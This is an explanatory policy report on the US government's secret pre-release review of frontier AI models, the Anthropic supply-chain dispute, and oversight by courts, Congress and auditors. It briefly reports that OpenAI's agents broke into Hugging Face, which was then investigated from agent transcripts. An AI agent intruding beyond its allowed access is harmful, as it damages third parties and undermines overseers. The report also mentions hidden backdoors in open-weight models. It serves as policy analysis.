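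CyberScoop reports that David Sacks called the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 "a game changer", because developers could comply without delaying releases. At Anthropic's pace that spring, a 90-day review of one model could have lasted until after the next was ready. Even so, the framework came too late for the models that most needed it that summer. By the deadline, Fable 5 had been out for 53 days and the public had been using GPT-5.6 for three weeks. Officials did gain a procedure for later models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, months before a normal rule could have been ready.

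### What public comment might have added

Public comment might have caught some of the order's problems. A start-up could have asked how to find out whether its model was covered. A security researcher could have objected to leaving out open-weight models, and officials would have had to give a reason. Someone would surely have asked whether the NSA Director sets the threshold, decides whether each model is covered, or does both.

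Large companies would still have had the most influence over a public comment process, because they can pay lawyers to write long and persuasive submissions, but at least their arguments would have been public. Officials also couldn't have asked for comments on the classified test tasks, but that is no reason to withhold the framework, which Constantin reports isn't classified. In 2024, BIS handled companies' secrets simply, by letting commenters send a confidential version for officials and another for the public.

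BIS's approach in 2024 also suggests that the government could have acted quickly and still taken public comment. BIS sent out a mandatory survey within 90 days and later asked the public about the permanent rule. The White House could likewise have used the framework from 1 August while publishing it for comment. A 30-day comment period that opened on Monday 3 August would have closed on 2 September, without delaying any reviews.

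## Effects on government purchasing, competition and access

Anthropic lets the US government test its models before release and signed the September accord, yet the Department of War excludes its products as a security risk. A company can therefore be a developer partner without being an acceptable supplier. The effects on purchasing are fairly well documented, because the dispute went to two courts. Most claims about competition are still predictions, and evidence on who has gained access to new models is limited so far.

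### The contract dispute

The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic's terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

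The two positions differ only where a use is legal but Anthropic's terms prohibit it. For example, if an agency can lawfully buy the location records of millions of Americans, a model could combine them into a profile of each person, which analysts would never have had time to do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that existing law wasn't written for such profiling, and that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Hegseth told him on 24 February that other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

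Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and the department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

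### Two designations and two rulings

The department relied on two statutes with similar purposes but different wording, and each led to a separate case.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can use it | Secretary of War | Head of a federal agency |
| Where the risk comes from | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Acts covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
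| What the supplier loses | Work on national security systems | Agency contracts, and subcontracts on work for the agency |
| Where a supplier can challenge it | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Latest ruling | Set aside, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In late March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the first designation and Trump's and Hegseth's broader bans. In August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that no law allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from dealing with Anthropic outside their military work.

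The government based its whole case for the designation on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a new contract. In the memo, Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Lin's order cites evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the company can't access, change or shut down a model once the department is running it. The government later argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

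The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once, and that a dispute over a military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him as saying that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower statute. He rejected the free speech claim because, in his view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions on regulation.

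Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" limit "manipulate" to subversive and deceptive acts, and that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own restrictions.

Lin and Katsas were partly looking at different risks. Anthropic can't access or change a model that the department already has, but it trains the next version, which the department will want within months. The same risk exists with every developer, though, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from the others in refusing the clause.

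The department was free to stop buying Claude, as Lin accepted. That alone wouldn't have removed it from contractors' products, and Katsas thought it reasonable to avoid a slow inquiry into every such use. But his reading is hard to limit. Under it, a company whose translation model refuses to translate instructions for torture might also "manipulate" its product to deny a function, even if it told every customer in advance. And any agency head can use the statute. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, argues that the ruling leaves contractors with less certainty.

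On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary and others "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The government was also expected to appeal against Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

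For now, Anthropic can't sell to the Department of War but can sell to other agencies. Defence contractors can't use Claude in their work for the department but can use it elsewhere. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, described the same split in April, after the two courts' first rulings, so the later decisions have changed little in practice.

The predicted losses were much larger. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government didn't rebut this estimate, but it remains untested because Lin's injunction has blocked the broadest measures.

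### OpenAI's classified agreement and the other suppliers

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause that lets the department use OpenAI's AI "for all lawful purposes", the principle Anthropic had rejected. But two of OpenAI's three red lines concern mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the same subjects as Anthropic's restrictions.

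To enforce these lines, OpenAI relies on the way it supplies the models. They run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, such as drones, where they might control a weapon directly. OpenAI also runs its own safety software, including classifiers it can update, and says this lets it check independently that the department isn't crossing the lines.

On this description, OpenAI has more control over a running model than Anthropic had. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in its contract, and it couldn't see the department's prompts. If the department's main fear was that a supplier might interfere during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more. A lawful request that crosses one of OpenAI's red lines would be hard to resolve, because the department could point to the clause and OpenAI could point to its safeguards. Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater"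 in a leaked memo to staff.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* reports that OpenAI told the government it didn't support the designation of its rival, and asked the department to offer the same terms to all AI companies.

On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks. Breaking Defense lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia. Outsiders can't tell whether the other companies got protections like OpenAI's. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

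The dispute pushed the department towards using several suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Michael considered relying on one model a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading model changes so often. On 10 September he said that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, a few weeks past the 180-day limit.

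It is less clear whether the military's AI got better or worse. Michael said that users of Maven, a military targeting and intelligence system, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and so had an interest in saying this. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. That official mostly blamed features missing from the government systems, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison doesn't show that the replacement models are worse.

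### What federal buyers check

An AI product offered as a cloud service needs approval under FedRAMP, a government-wide security programme, before a federal agency uses it. The military rates its networks by "Impact Level", with levels 6 and 7 for the classified networks in the May agreements. A company that handles classified work needs a facility security clearance, for which officials vet the company itself. The contract then sets out what the agency can do with the product.

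Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, FedRAMP "High" approval in June 2025, and an agreement worth up to $200 million that July. Its two restrictions were in place throughout, and the department had recorded no concern about them as a supply-chain risk. A good record therefore gives a supplier limited protection if a later dispute over contract terms can lead to a finding about security.

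Section 4713 has some safeguards. The agency head must find in writing that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. The agency should normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, though it can delay this in an emergency. The department claimed urgency and notified Anthropic afterwards. The D.C. Circuit held that any error was harmless because Anthropic had since made its arguments to Hegseth and lost. This ruling considerably weakens the safeguard of advance notice, since an official who has already announced a decision is less likely to change it.

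### Whether pre-release review helps to win contracts

None of these checks depends on whether a developer has taken part in pre-release review. The June order doesn't offer participants any preference in contracts, and nobody has reported one in the August framework.

The classified agreements of May also suggest that testing partnerships and contracts are separate. By 5 May, NIST had announced CAISI agreements with four of the eight suppliers or their subsidiaries, namely Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX's subsidiary xAI. It had announced none with the other four, Amazon, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection. Anthropic had a CAISI agreement but was excluded from the contracts. The comparison is imperfect because some of these companies mainly supply chips or cloud services, and the contracts came before the August framework.

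An informal advantage is more plausible. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says that designation and contact with officials may affect "government-partnership opportunities". The department and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before using it, and presumably do the same with other companies' models. If the NSA has just spent 30 days studying a model, officials might reuse the results and approve it sooner. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", which suggests that some of them expect something in return.

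The government's use of Mythos shows how separate the two decisions can be. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the NSA and NASA began deploying the model in April. The NSA is part of the Department of War, which had ordered the removal of Anthropic's products the month before. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that in May, government lawyers defended the designation in court while officials were working out how to use Mythos against cyber threats. An agency may distrust a supplier's contract terms and still badly want its best model, but these efforts to use Mythos make it hard to believe that officials really saw Anthropic as a likely saboteur.

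### Smaller and open-weight developers

The August framework covers only closed models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that smaller and open-weight developers worry customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model.

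This could happen without any official seal of approval. A hospital might have to choose between a closed model that the NSA has examined and an open one that performs equally well at half the price. If attackers later broke in through the AI system, the hospital's lawyers would much rather defend the first choice. McDermott warns that the voluntary procedure could become a "standard of care", the level of caution courts expect when deciding whether somebody was negligent. Insurers might also start to ask about it.

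A review would be a poor reason to trust a model in this way. Government testers examine whether a model is dangerous in the hands of attackers, and their findings are little help in judging whether it's safe for a hospital to use. A covered model is one that the government has found to be unusually good at hacking. Because the results are classified, a developer could truthfully advertise that the government had reviewed its model even if the review went badly.

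Developers outside the framework, by contrast, face fewer hurdles. A closed developer with a lead of four to seven months over open models at hacking uses up between two-sevenths and half of that lead if it gives the government 30 days of access, and then its early-access partners another 30, before public release. An open-weight competitor can release its model as soon as it is ready.

Taking part may also limit a developer's own research. Nolan reads the framework's reported limit on employees' access during a review as applying to the developer's staff rather than to officials. If she is right, a leading company would lose some use of its best model in its research for up to a month, a serious loss when developers rely on AI to write much of their code.

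There is little sign so far that customers insist on reviewed models. Reflection, which DW describes as a maker of open-source AI, won one of the classified agreements in May, although this was before the framework existed. Many American companies have chosen Chinese open-weight models, which no US agency approved before release. The worry that customers will insist on review seems most realistic for banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses, which have to justify their choices to supervisors and insurers, whereas software start-ups mostly care about price and quality.

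Secrecy makes the problem worse because customers can't tell why a model is missing from the framework. A developer might have been left out because its weights are open, its model isn't dangerous enough, or it never asked to be included.

### Chinese open-weight models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's article that month, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, they found that both start-ups and large companies use the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen want fewer companies to use these models, so their account of the models' appeal is fairly credible.

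The chairmen call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. The effect would depend on how Congress or the agencies worded any ban. A narrow ban would stop a contractor from putting a Chinese model into software it delivers to an agency, while a broad one might also cover an engineer who used Cursor for an afternoon on a federal project, even if the final product contained nothing from the model.

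The security risk depends partly on how a company uses the model. If the company runs the downloaded weights on its own servers, the developer in China doesn't see its data, as it would if the company sent prompts to a service there. But somebody may still have trained the model to behave badly in rare situations, such as by adding a subtle flaw to code for a power station. Testing can't rule this out, because testers don't know which situation to test. The risk may justify a ban for a power station, but it matters much less for a model that summarises restaurant reviews.

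The August framework doesn't help here. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the text explicitly says nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The administration has considered other tools, including:

- an order letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches;
- the Entity List, which would cut the developers off from American business without a licence;
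- an official advisory discouraging companies from using the models.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed American companies dominating the market than of Chinese competition. The framework gives Chinese developers nothing new and slows their closed American competitors by a month or two at most, though Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, thought it could give the Chinese developers a "boost". A ban on Chinese models in federal work would probably matter more. American open-weight developers such as Reflection would be among those to benefit most, since their models offer the same freedom to customise as Chinese ones.

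### Agencies, hospitals, banks and utilities

Under section 2(c) of the June order, CISA should help small hospitals and banks get AI security tools. The section also covers federal agencies and local utilities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). None of these organisations has a right to a covered model. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) says only that they "may" get one.

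Large organisations have gained access to frontier models mostly without the help of section 2(c). JPMorganChase had Mythos from the first day in April, and the White House budget office was soon reported to be setting up procedures for agencies to use it. In June, Morgan Lewis (2026) wrote that the order "could accelerate" access for small operators, but there is still no public evidence that a rural hospital or community bank has received a covered model through the agency.

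A small hospital might not gain much from direct access. Suppose its two IT workers use a covered model to find 300 flaws in the hospital's scanners and patient records system. They can change some settings and disconnect a few machines, but only the manufacturers can repair the software. The hospital would benefit more if those manufacturers had the model a month earlier. The same is true of a community bank that rents its main software from a larger company. Section 2(c) seems more useful for problems within operators' control, such as badly configured networks, provided that CISA also supplies people who can act on the results.

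The supply-chain dispute could have damaged this kind of access. Hegseth's February announcement would have forbidden military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Google and Microsoft, which both supply the military, joined Project Glasswing at its launch on 7 April, less than two weeks after Lin blocked the ban. Without her injunction, they would probably have had to choose between their military contracts and early use of Mythos. A local utility that sells electricity to an army base might have faced the same choice.

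### Foreign governments and companies

The June order lets developers give early access to "other trusted partners" but, as Latham & Watkins points out, doesn't define the term. The wording doesn't exclude a German bank or the Japanese government, or guarantee that they will be included. The little evidence from last summer is mixed. The Commerce Department's June list for Mythos 5 left out foreign organisations, but OpenAI planned to add some to its GPT-5.6 preview.

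Foreign defenders benefit somewhat even without access to the model. If an American partner finds a flaw in a widely used web browser, the repair protects users everywhere. But no American company is likely to check the software behind the Danish tax system or a French railway's signals. Those systems need a local partner with access to the model. Once similar open-weight models appear, attackers can use them to look for the same flaws. The case for including allies is therefore strongest for systems that only they use. But each additional partner is another place from which someone could steal or misuse access, and American officials can't easily investigate a leak abroad.

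The order doesn't limit the procedure to American companies, so a foreign developer such as Mistral could presumably ask whether one of its models is covered. But to take part, Mistral would have to hand an unreleased model to the American government, whose main expert on the subject is an electronic spying agency. The French government might well object. Mistral can stay out for now without any obvious disadvantage, though that would change if American banks began to insist on reviewed models.

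Foreign customers have also learned that American officials can cut off their access at short notice, as happened with Anthropic's models in June. Some will probably keep a second supplier, and an open-weight model is the safest choice because nobody can switch it off. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so restrictions on American closed models may push foreign companies towards the products that the House chairmen want to keep out of federal work.

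## Oversight by legislatures, courts, auditors and the public

The NSA Director could designate the wrong model, or White House officials could remove a bank from an early-access list because its owner had given money to the other party. To correct either decision, someone outside the executive branch would have to find out about it and have the power to act. Congress and the courts have that power, but the White House has shown them little of the process. The auditors in the September accord should see more, but they will check the developers' work, not the government's.

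### The unpublished framework

The June order classifies the NSA's tests and threshold but not the August framework, and policymakers had expected to see the details, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). But on 3 August a White House official said that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The remark doesn't explain why the White House wanted to keep the framework private. Axios pointed out the next day that the order doesn't require publication.

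On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies, 28 organisations in all, wrote to President Trump asking him to release the framework (ARI, 2026). Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the groups came from both left and right. They included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, as well as the R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity, which usually want less regulation. The groups accepted that the government might need to withhold some passages, but they wanted to know the framework's standards, requirements and structure, and how it works in practice.

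They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. They also pointed out that Congress was trying to write rules for frontier AI without seeing the administration's existing rules. The second argument seems stronger, because a committee can't sensibly decide whether to make a 30-day review mandatory, for example, if it doesn't know what happens during a voluntary one.

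### The freedom of information suit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group said it wanted the framework's text, the terms, the participants and the way officials decide who gets access, but not the classified benchmark or threshold. The government sent 132 pages in mid-September, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

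On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied to a narrower version of the request. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and refused to release any of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The office did have to provide an index of what it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises:

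- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of the executive order from 24 May, including discussion of legal authority with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch;
- 28 emails and letters to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, identifying partners whom officials had cleared for early access to a covered model.

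The framework's date in the index supports the White House's claim that it met its deadline. The framework is seven pages long, which is short for a text that should cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property, so even the companies that have read it may still have many questions. The emails suggest that officials were still clearing partners in September, more than two months after GPT-5.6 went on general release, so approving customers was not just an ad hoc measure for that model. The only record the office identified on the framework's legal authority was a draft older than the order.

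The government is withholding the framework mainly on the ground that releasing it could cause "grave damage to national security". The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. Perhaps somebody classified the framework later, or only part of it is sensitive. The government has a better argument for withholding the partners' names, which it says come from confidential customer lists that developers submitted. A judge can read the records privately and order the government to release some or all of them, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November.

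The public may also be getting less information about the tests themselves. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the June order. It isn't clear how widely the pause applied, since CAISI's results on the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out in July.

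### Questions from Congress

On 3 August five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models (Washington Examiner, *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*, 2026). They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and a public framework in law (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They argued partly on commercial grounds, warning against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models while Chinese ones look cheaper and more predictable (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

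In late September, Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked for formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). In October, the Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked how much the industry had influenced the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

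Officials can ignore a senator's letter. Committees can issue subpoenas, but normally only with the majority party's support, and Democrats were in the minority. Hearings can also work better than letters, because members can ask follow-up questions. At the House hearing in July, for example, Kessler warned of the tools he had against uncooperative developers in answer to a member's question.

Congress has more leverage over a programme that needs legislation. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, relies on liability protections that expire unless Congress renews them. According to Protect Democracy, an official admitted that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Members could therefore demand to see the clearinghouse's terms before voting on renewal. The August framework seems to need no new law, so they have no similar opportunity to demand its terms.

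The government can keep information from the public and still share it with Congress. Both chambers have intelligence committees whose members and staff already handle classified information about the NSA. They could review the threshold and a few designations without revealing either. Gillibrand sits on the Senate committee, and her need to ask such basic questions suggests that this oversight wasn't working well, at least as of August.

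### What a company could challenge

Like most executive orders, the June order has a clause that prevents anyone from enforcing it against the government in court. A developer therefore can't sue under the order if officials keep its model for 40 days instead of 30, and a rural hospital can't sue under it if CISA never offers it any tools. But companies keep their rights under statutes and the Constitution, which is how Anthropic could fight its supply-chain designation.

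A company would usually challenge an agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside actions that are arbitrary, exceed the agency's legal powers or skip a required procedure. The company can normally challenge only a final decision with legal consequences. Designating a covered frontier model probably has no such consequences, because the developer can decline the review and release the model anyway.

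A mandatory system would be much easier to challenge in court. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, courts would probably stop any permit requirement that has no plausible basis in a statute. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) also concludes that an approval system for AI models would need new legislation, partly because of the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. Keeping the review voluntary avoids this problem for the White House, but it deprives developers of their best chance to have a judge examine how officials run the review.

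A developer could argue in court that the review is compulsory in practice. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a right-leaning think tank, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both argue this, and Kessler's warning would be useful evidence. If officials used export controls again, the developer would have fewer options, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on court review. The developer could still argue that the export law doesn't cover remote use of a model, or that officials violated the Constitution.

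A bank that wanted early access and didn't get it would be in an even weaker position. It has no right to buy an unreleased model, and the government could say the developer made the choice. The 28 emails and letters might disprove that, but the bank can't see them, and as Protect Democracy writes, "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify."

One of two First Amendment arguments is that a model is speech, so a government that delays its release is censoring it in advance. The closest precedent is *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about a researcher who needed an export licence to publish encryption software. A district court agreed that his software was speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit declined to extend this to object code, because object code instructs a computer instead of communicating with people. Mark and Scher think courts would similarly protect the algorithms behind a model but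 not its weights. The decision isn't binding, so the question remains open.

Even if a court treated models as speech, Mark and Scher expect it would accept an approval system with proper procedural safeguards. In film censorship cases, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. The August framework reportedly has the 30-day limit, but no known way to get a judge's review. The June directive against Anthropic had no time limit, and Anthropic got no hearing before it took effect.

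The other argument is retaliation, meaning that officials punished a company for its opinions. This argument doesn't depend on whether a model is speech. Judge Lin accepted a retaliation claim from Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit rejected one in the parallel case. Both courts had public statements by Trump and Hegseth to examine. A developer whose preferred partners disappeared from a list without explanation would have no such statements, and to win it would probably need a leak or an email that revealed the officials' motive.

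### What the accord's auditors will check

Each of the accord's six signatories has promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December. The commitments Stan lists include little beyond that, and they leave the companies to decide most of what determines an audit's quality.

Auditors will check each company against standards that the company writes itself. If one company requires a hacking test for every new model and another requires it only when staff consider it necessary, the second could release a dangerous model without the test and still pass its audit. Common standards may come later, since the signatories agreed to work on them together, but the companies would still be writing the standards used to audit them.

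The companies also choose and pay the auditors. The same is true of financial audits, but the law requires those audits, a regulator inspects the audit firms and investors can sue them. The accord has no such protections. A company that dislikes its auditor's findings could hire a different one the next year, and probably few qualified organisations could afford to lose a customer like Google.

An auditor's access may matter even more. One auditor might read a company's safety policy, interview three managers and confirm that the policy exists. Another might get the training records, the right to question any employee and the model without its safeguards. Both would count as external auditors under the December commitments, which also don't require anyone to publish the results.

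Developers can arrange a serious outside review when they want to. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company invited two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Protect Democracy notes that they worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. The public learned far more about this incident in six weeks than it has about the August framework in four months. But OpenAI chose the investigators, and the break-in was already public when it invited them. Developers may give less help to an auditor who finds an embarrassing problem that isn't yet public.

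ARI (2026) and other groups anticipated these weaknesses. On 16 September, two weeks before the accord, they told Senate leaders that audits must be mandatory and independent, because voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

The government can ask the companies about their progress through its AI task force, which Stan reports is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Emil Michael, one of the vice chairs, negotiated with Anthropic for the Department of War and wrote the memo behind the company's designation. If the task force criticised Anthropic's controls more harshly than those of its rivals, it would be hard to tell whether the controls were worse or the old dispute was continuing. Published audits would help settle this.

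### Temporary orders and court-ordered blocking

The FRONTIER Act would make oversight mostly civilian. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, receive incident reports, and license independent verification organisations. Large developers would have to undergo a yearly compliance audit and publish a redacted report of it. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

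This fixes several of the accord's problems. The developer would still pay its verifier, but the government could revoke the verifier's licence. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the industry. The Under Secretary's independence is more doubtful, since the Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official. Senate confirmation would at least let senators question a nominee in public.

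The bill would also let the Secretary temporarily restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The Secretary would have to give reasons for the order, state the conditions for lifting it, and send it to Congress. The developer could get a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington.

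The bill's 45-day limit wouldn't have helped in the case of Anthropic's Fable in June, because the export controls lasted only 18 days, but the duty to give reasons and the hearing might have. Under the bill, a model's help to attackers counts towards catastrophic risk only if that help isn't otherwise publicly available and threatens at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. If Anthropic was right that much weaker models could write the same exploit code, the Secretary would probably have lost.

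However, the bill makes these orders the exclusive federal means of restricting a model only when the grounds are imminent catastrophic risk. The June directive cited export law on emerging technologies and foreign military intelligence. Unless Congress closed this gap, a future Secretary could claim those grounds and skip the hearing.

Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to go to court before blocking a model, rather than leave judicial review until afterwards. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. The government would have to show that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, partly because the outside evaluators wouldn't need a licence. The draft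 would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Requiring a court order first is a good protection against favouritism, because an official with a grudge would need evidence that persuades a judge. But it can cause delay. Courts can issue temporary orders within hours, but a judge unfamiliar with jailbreaks may reasonably want a few days to understand one. The developer of a closed model can still switch it off if the judge later agrees with the government, but a few days could be too late for an open-weight model, since nobody can recall the copies. The FRONTIER Act's approach therefore seems better just before an open release, and Anthropic's seems better for a closed model already on the market.

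### Published criteria and appeals in the EU

The EU's AI Act, unlike the June order, publishes its criteria and lets a developer contest a designation before the European Commission. A developer that still disagrees normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The Commission can also fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model, and the EU's courts can review those decisions.

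These rights are weaker in practice than they look, because a case before the General Court often takes more than a year and the designation normally stays in force meanwhile. The developer may have replaced the model twice before the court decides. But the Commission has to write down its reasons, and knowing that a court may read them probably makes it more careful.

| | June order and August framework | FRONTIER Act bill | Anthropic's draft bill | EU AI Act |
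| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | Which models are covered and which partners get early access | Whether to restrict a dangerous model | Whether to block a dangerous model | Which models have systemic risk |
| Who makes it | NSA Director for models; developers and officials for partners | Secretary of Commerce | A court, at the government's request | European Commission |
| Published test | No | Yes | Yes, if enacted | Yes |
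| How a developer can contest it | No known procedure | Hearing, then federal court | In court, before the block | Arguments to the Commission, then EU courts |

None of the other three arrangements covers early-access partners, because only the American government clears them. Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as described, a bank left off a list would still have no way to find out why.

### Expertise, favouritism and dependence on developers

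There is a good case for having the NSA do the technical work. Its staff know how foreign intelligence services attack networks, and other agencies are short of people. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, while the NSA has largely escaped such cuts, although the administration removed its leaders last year. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained in June that the government had hired no experts and had an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. The NSA could make designations more rigorous than that. But it can run good tests without keeping its threshold secret, and its hacking skill doesn't help it decide whether a credit union should get a model before a hospital.

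Favouritism is most likely in the choice of trusted partners, because there is no test score to dispute. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) says in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has a record of playing companies off against each other and retaliating against AI developers. The Brennan Center says some developers gave large sums to Trump or to projects connected with him while asking for regulatory exemptions. There is no public evidence that officials have picked or rejected an early-access partner for such reasons, but the names and criteria are secret, so there wouldn't be much evidence even if they had.

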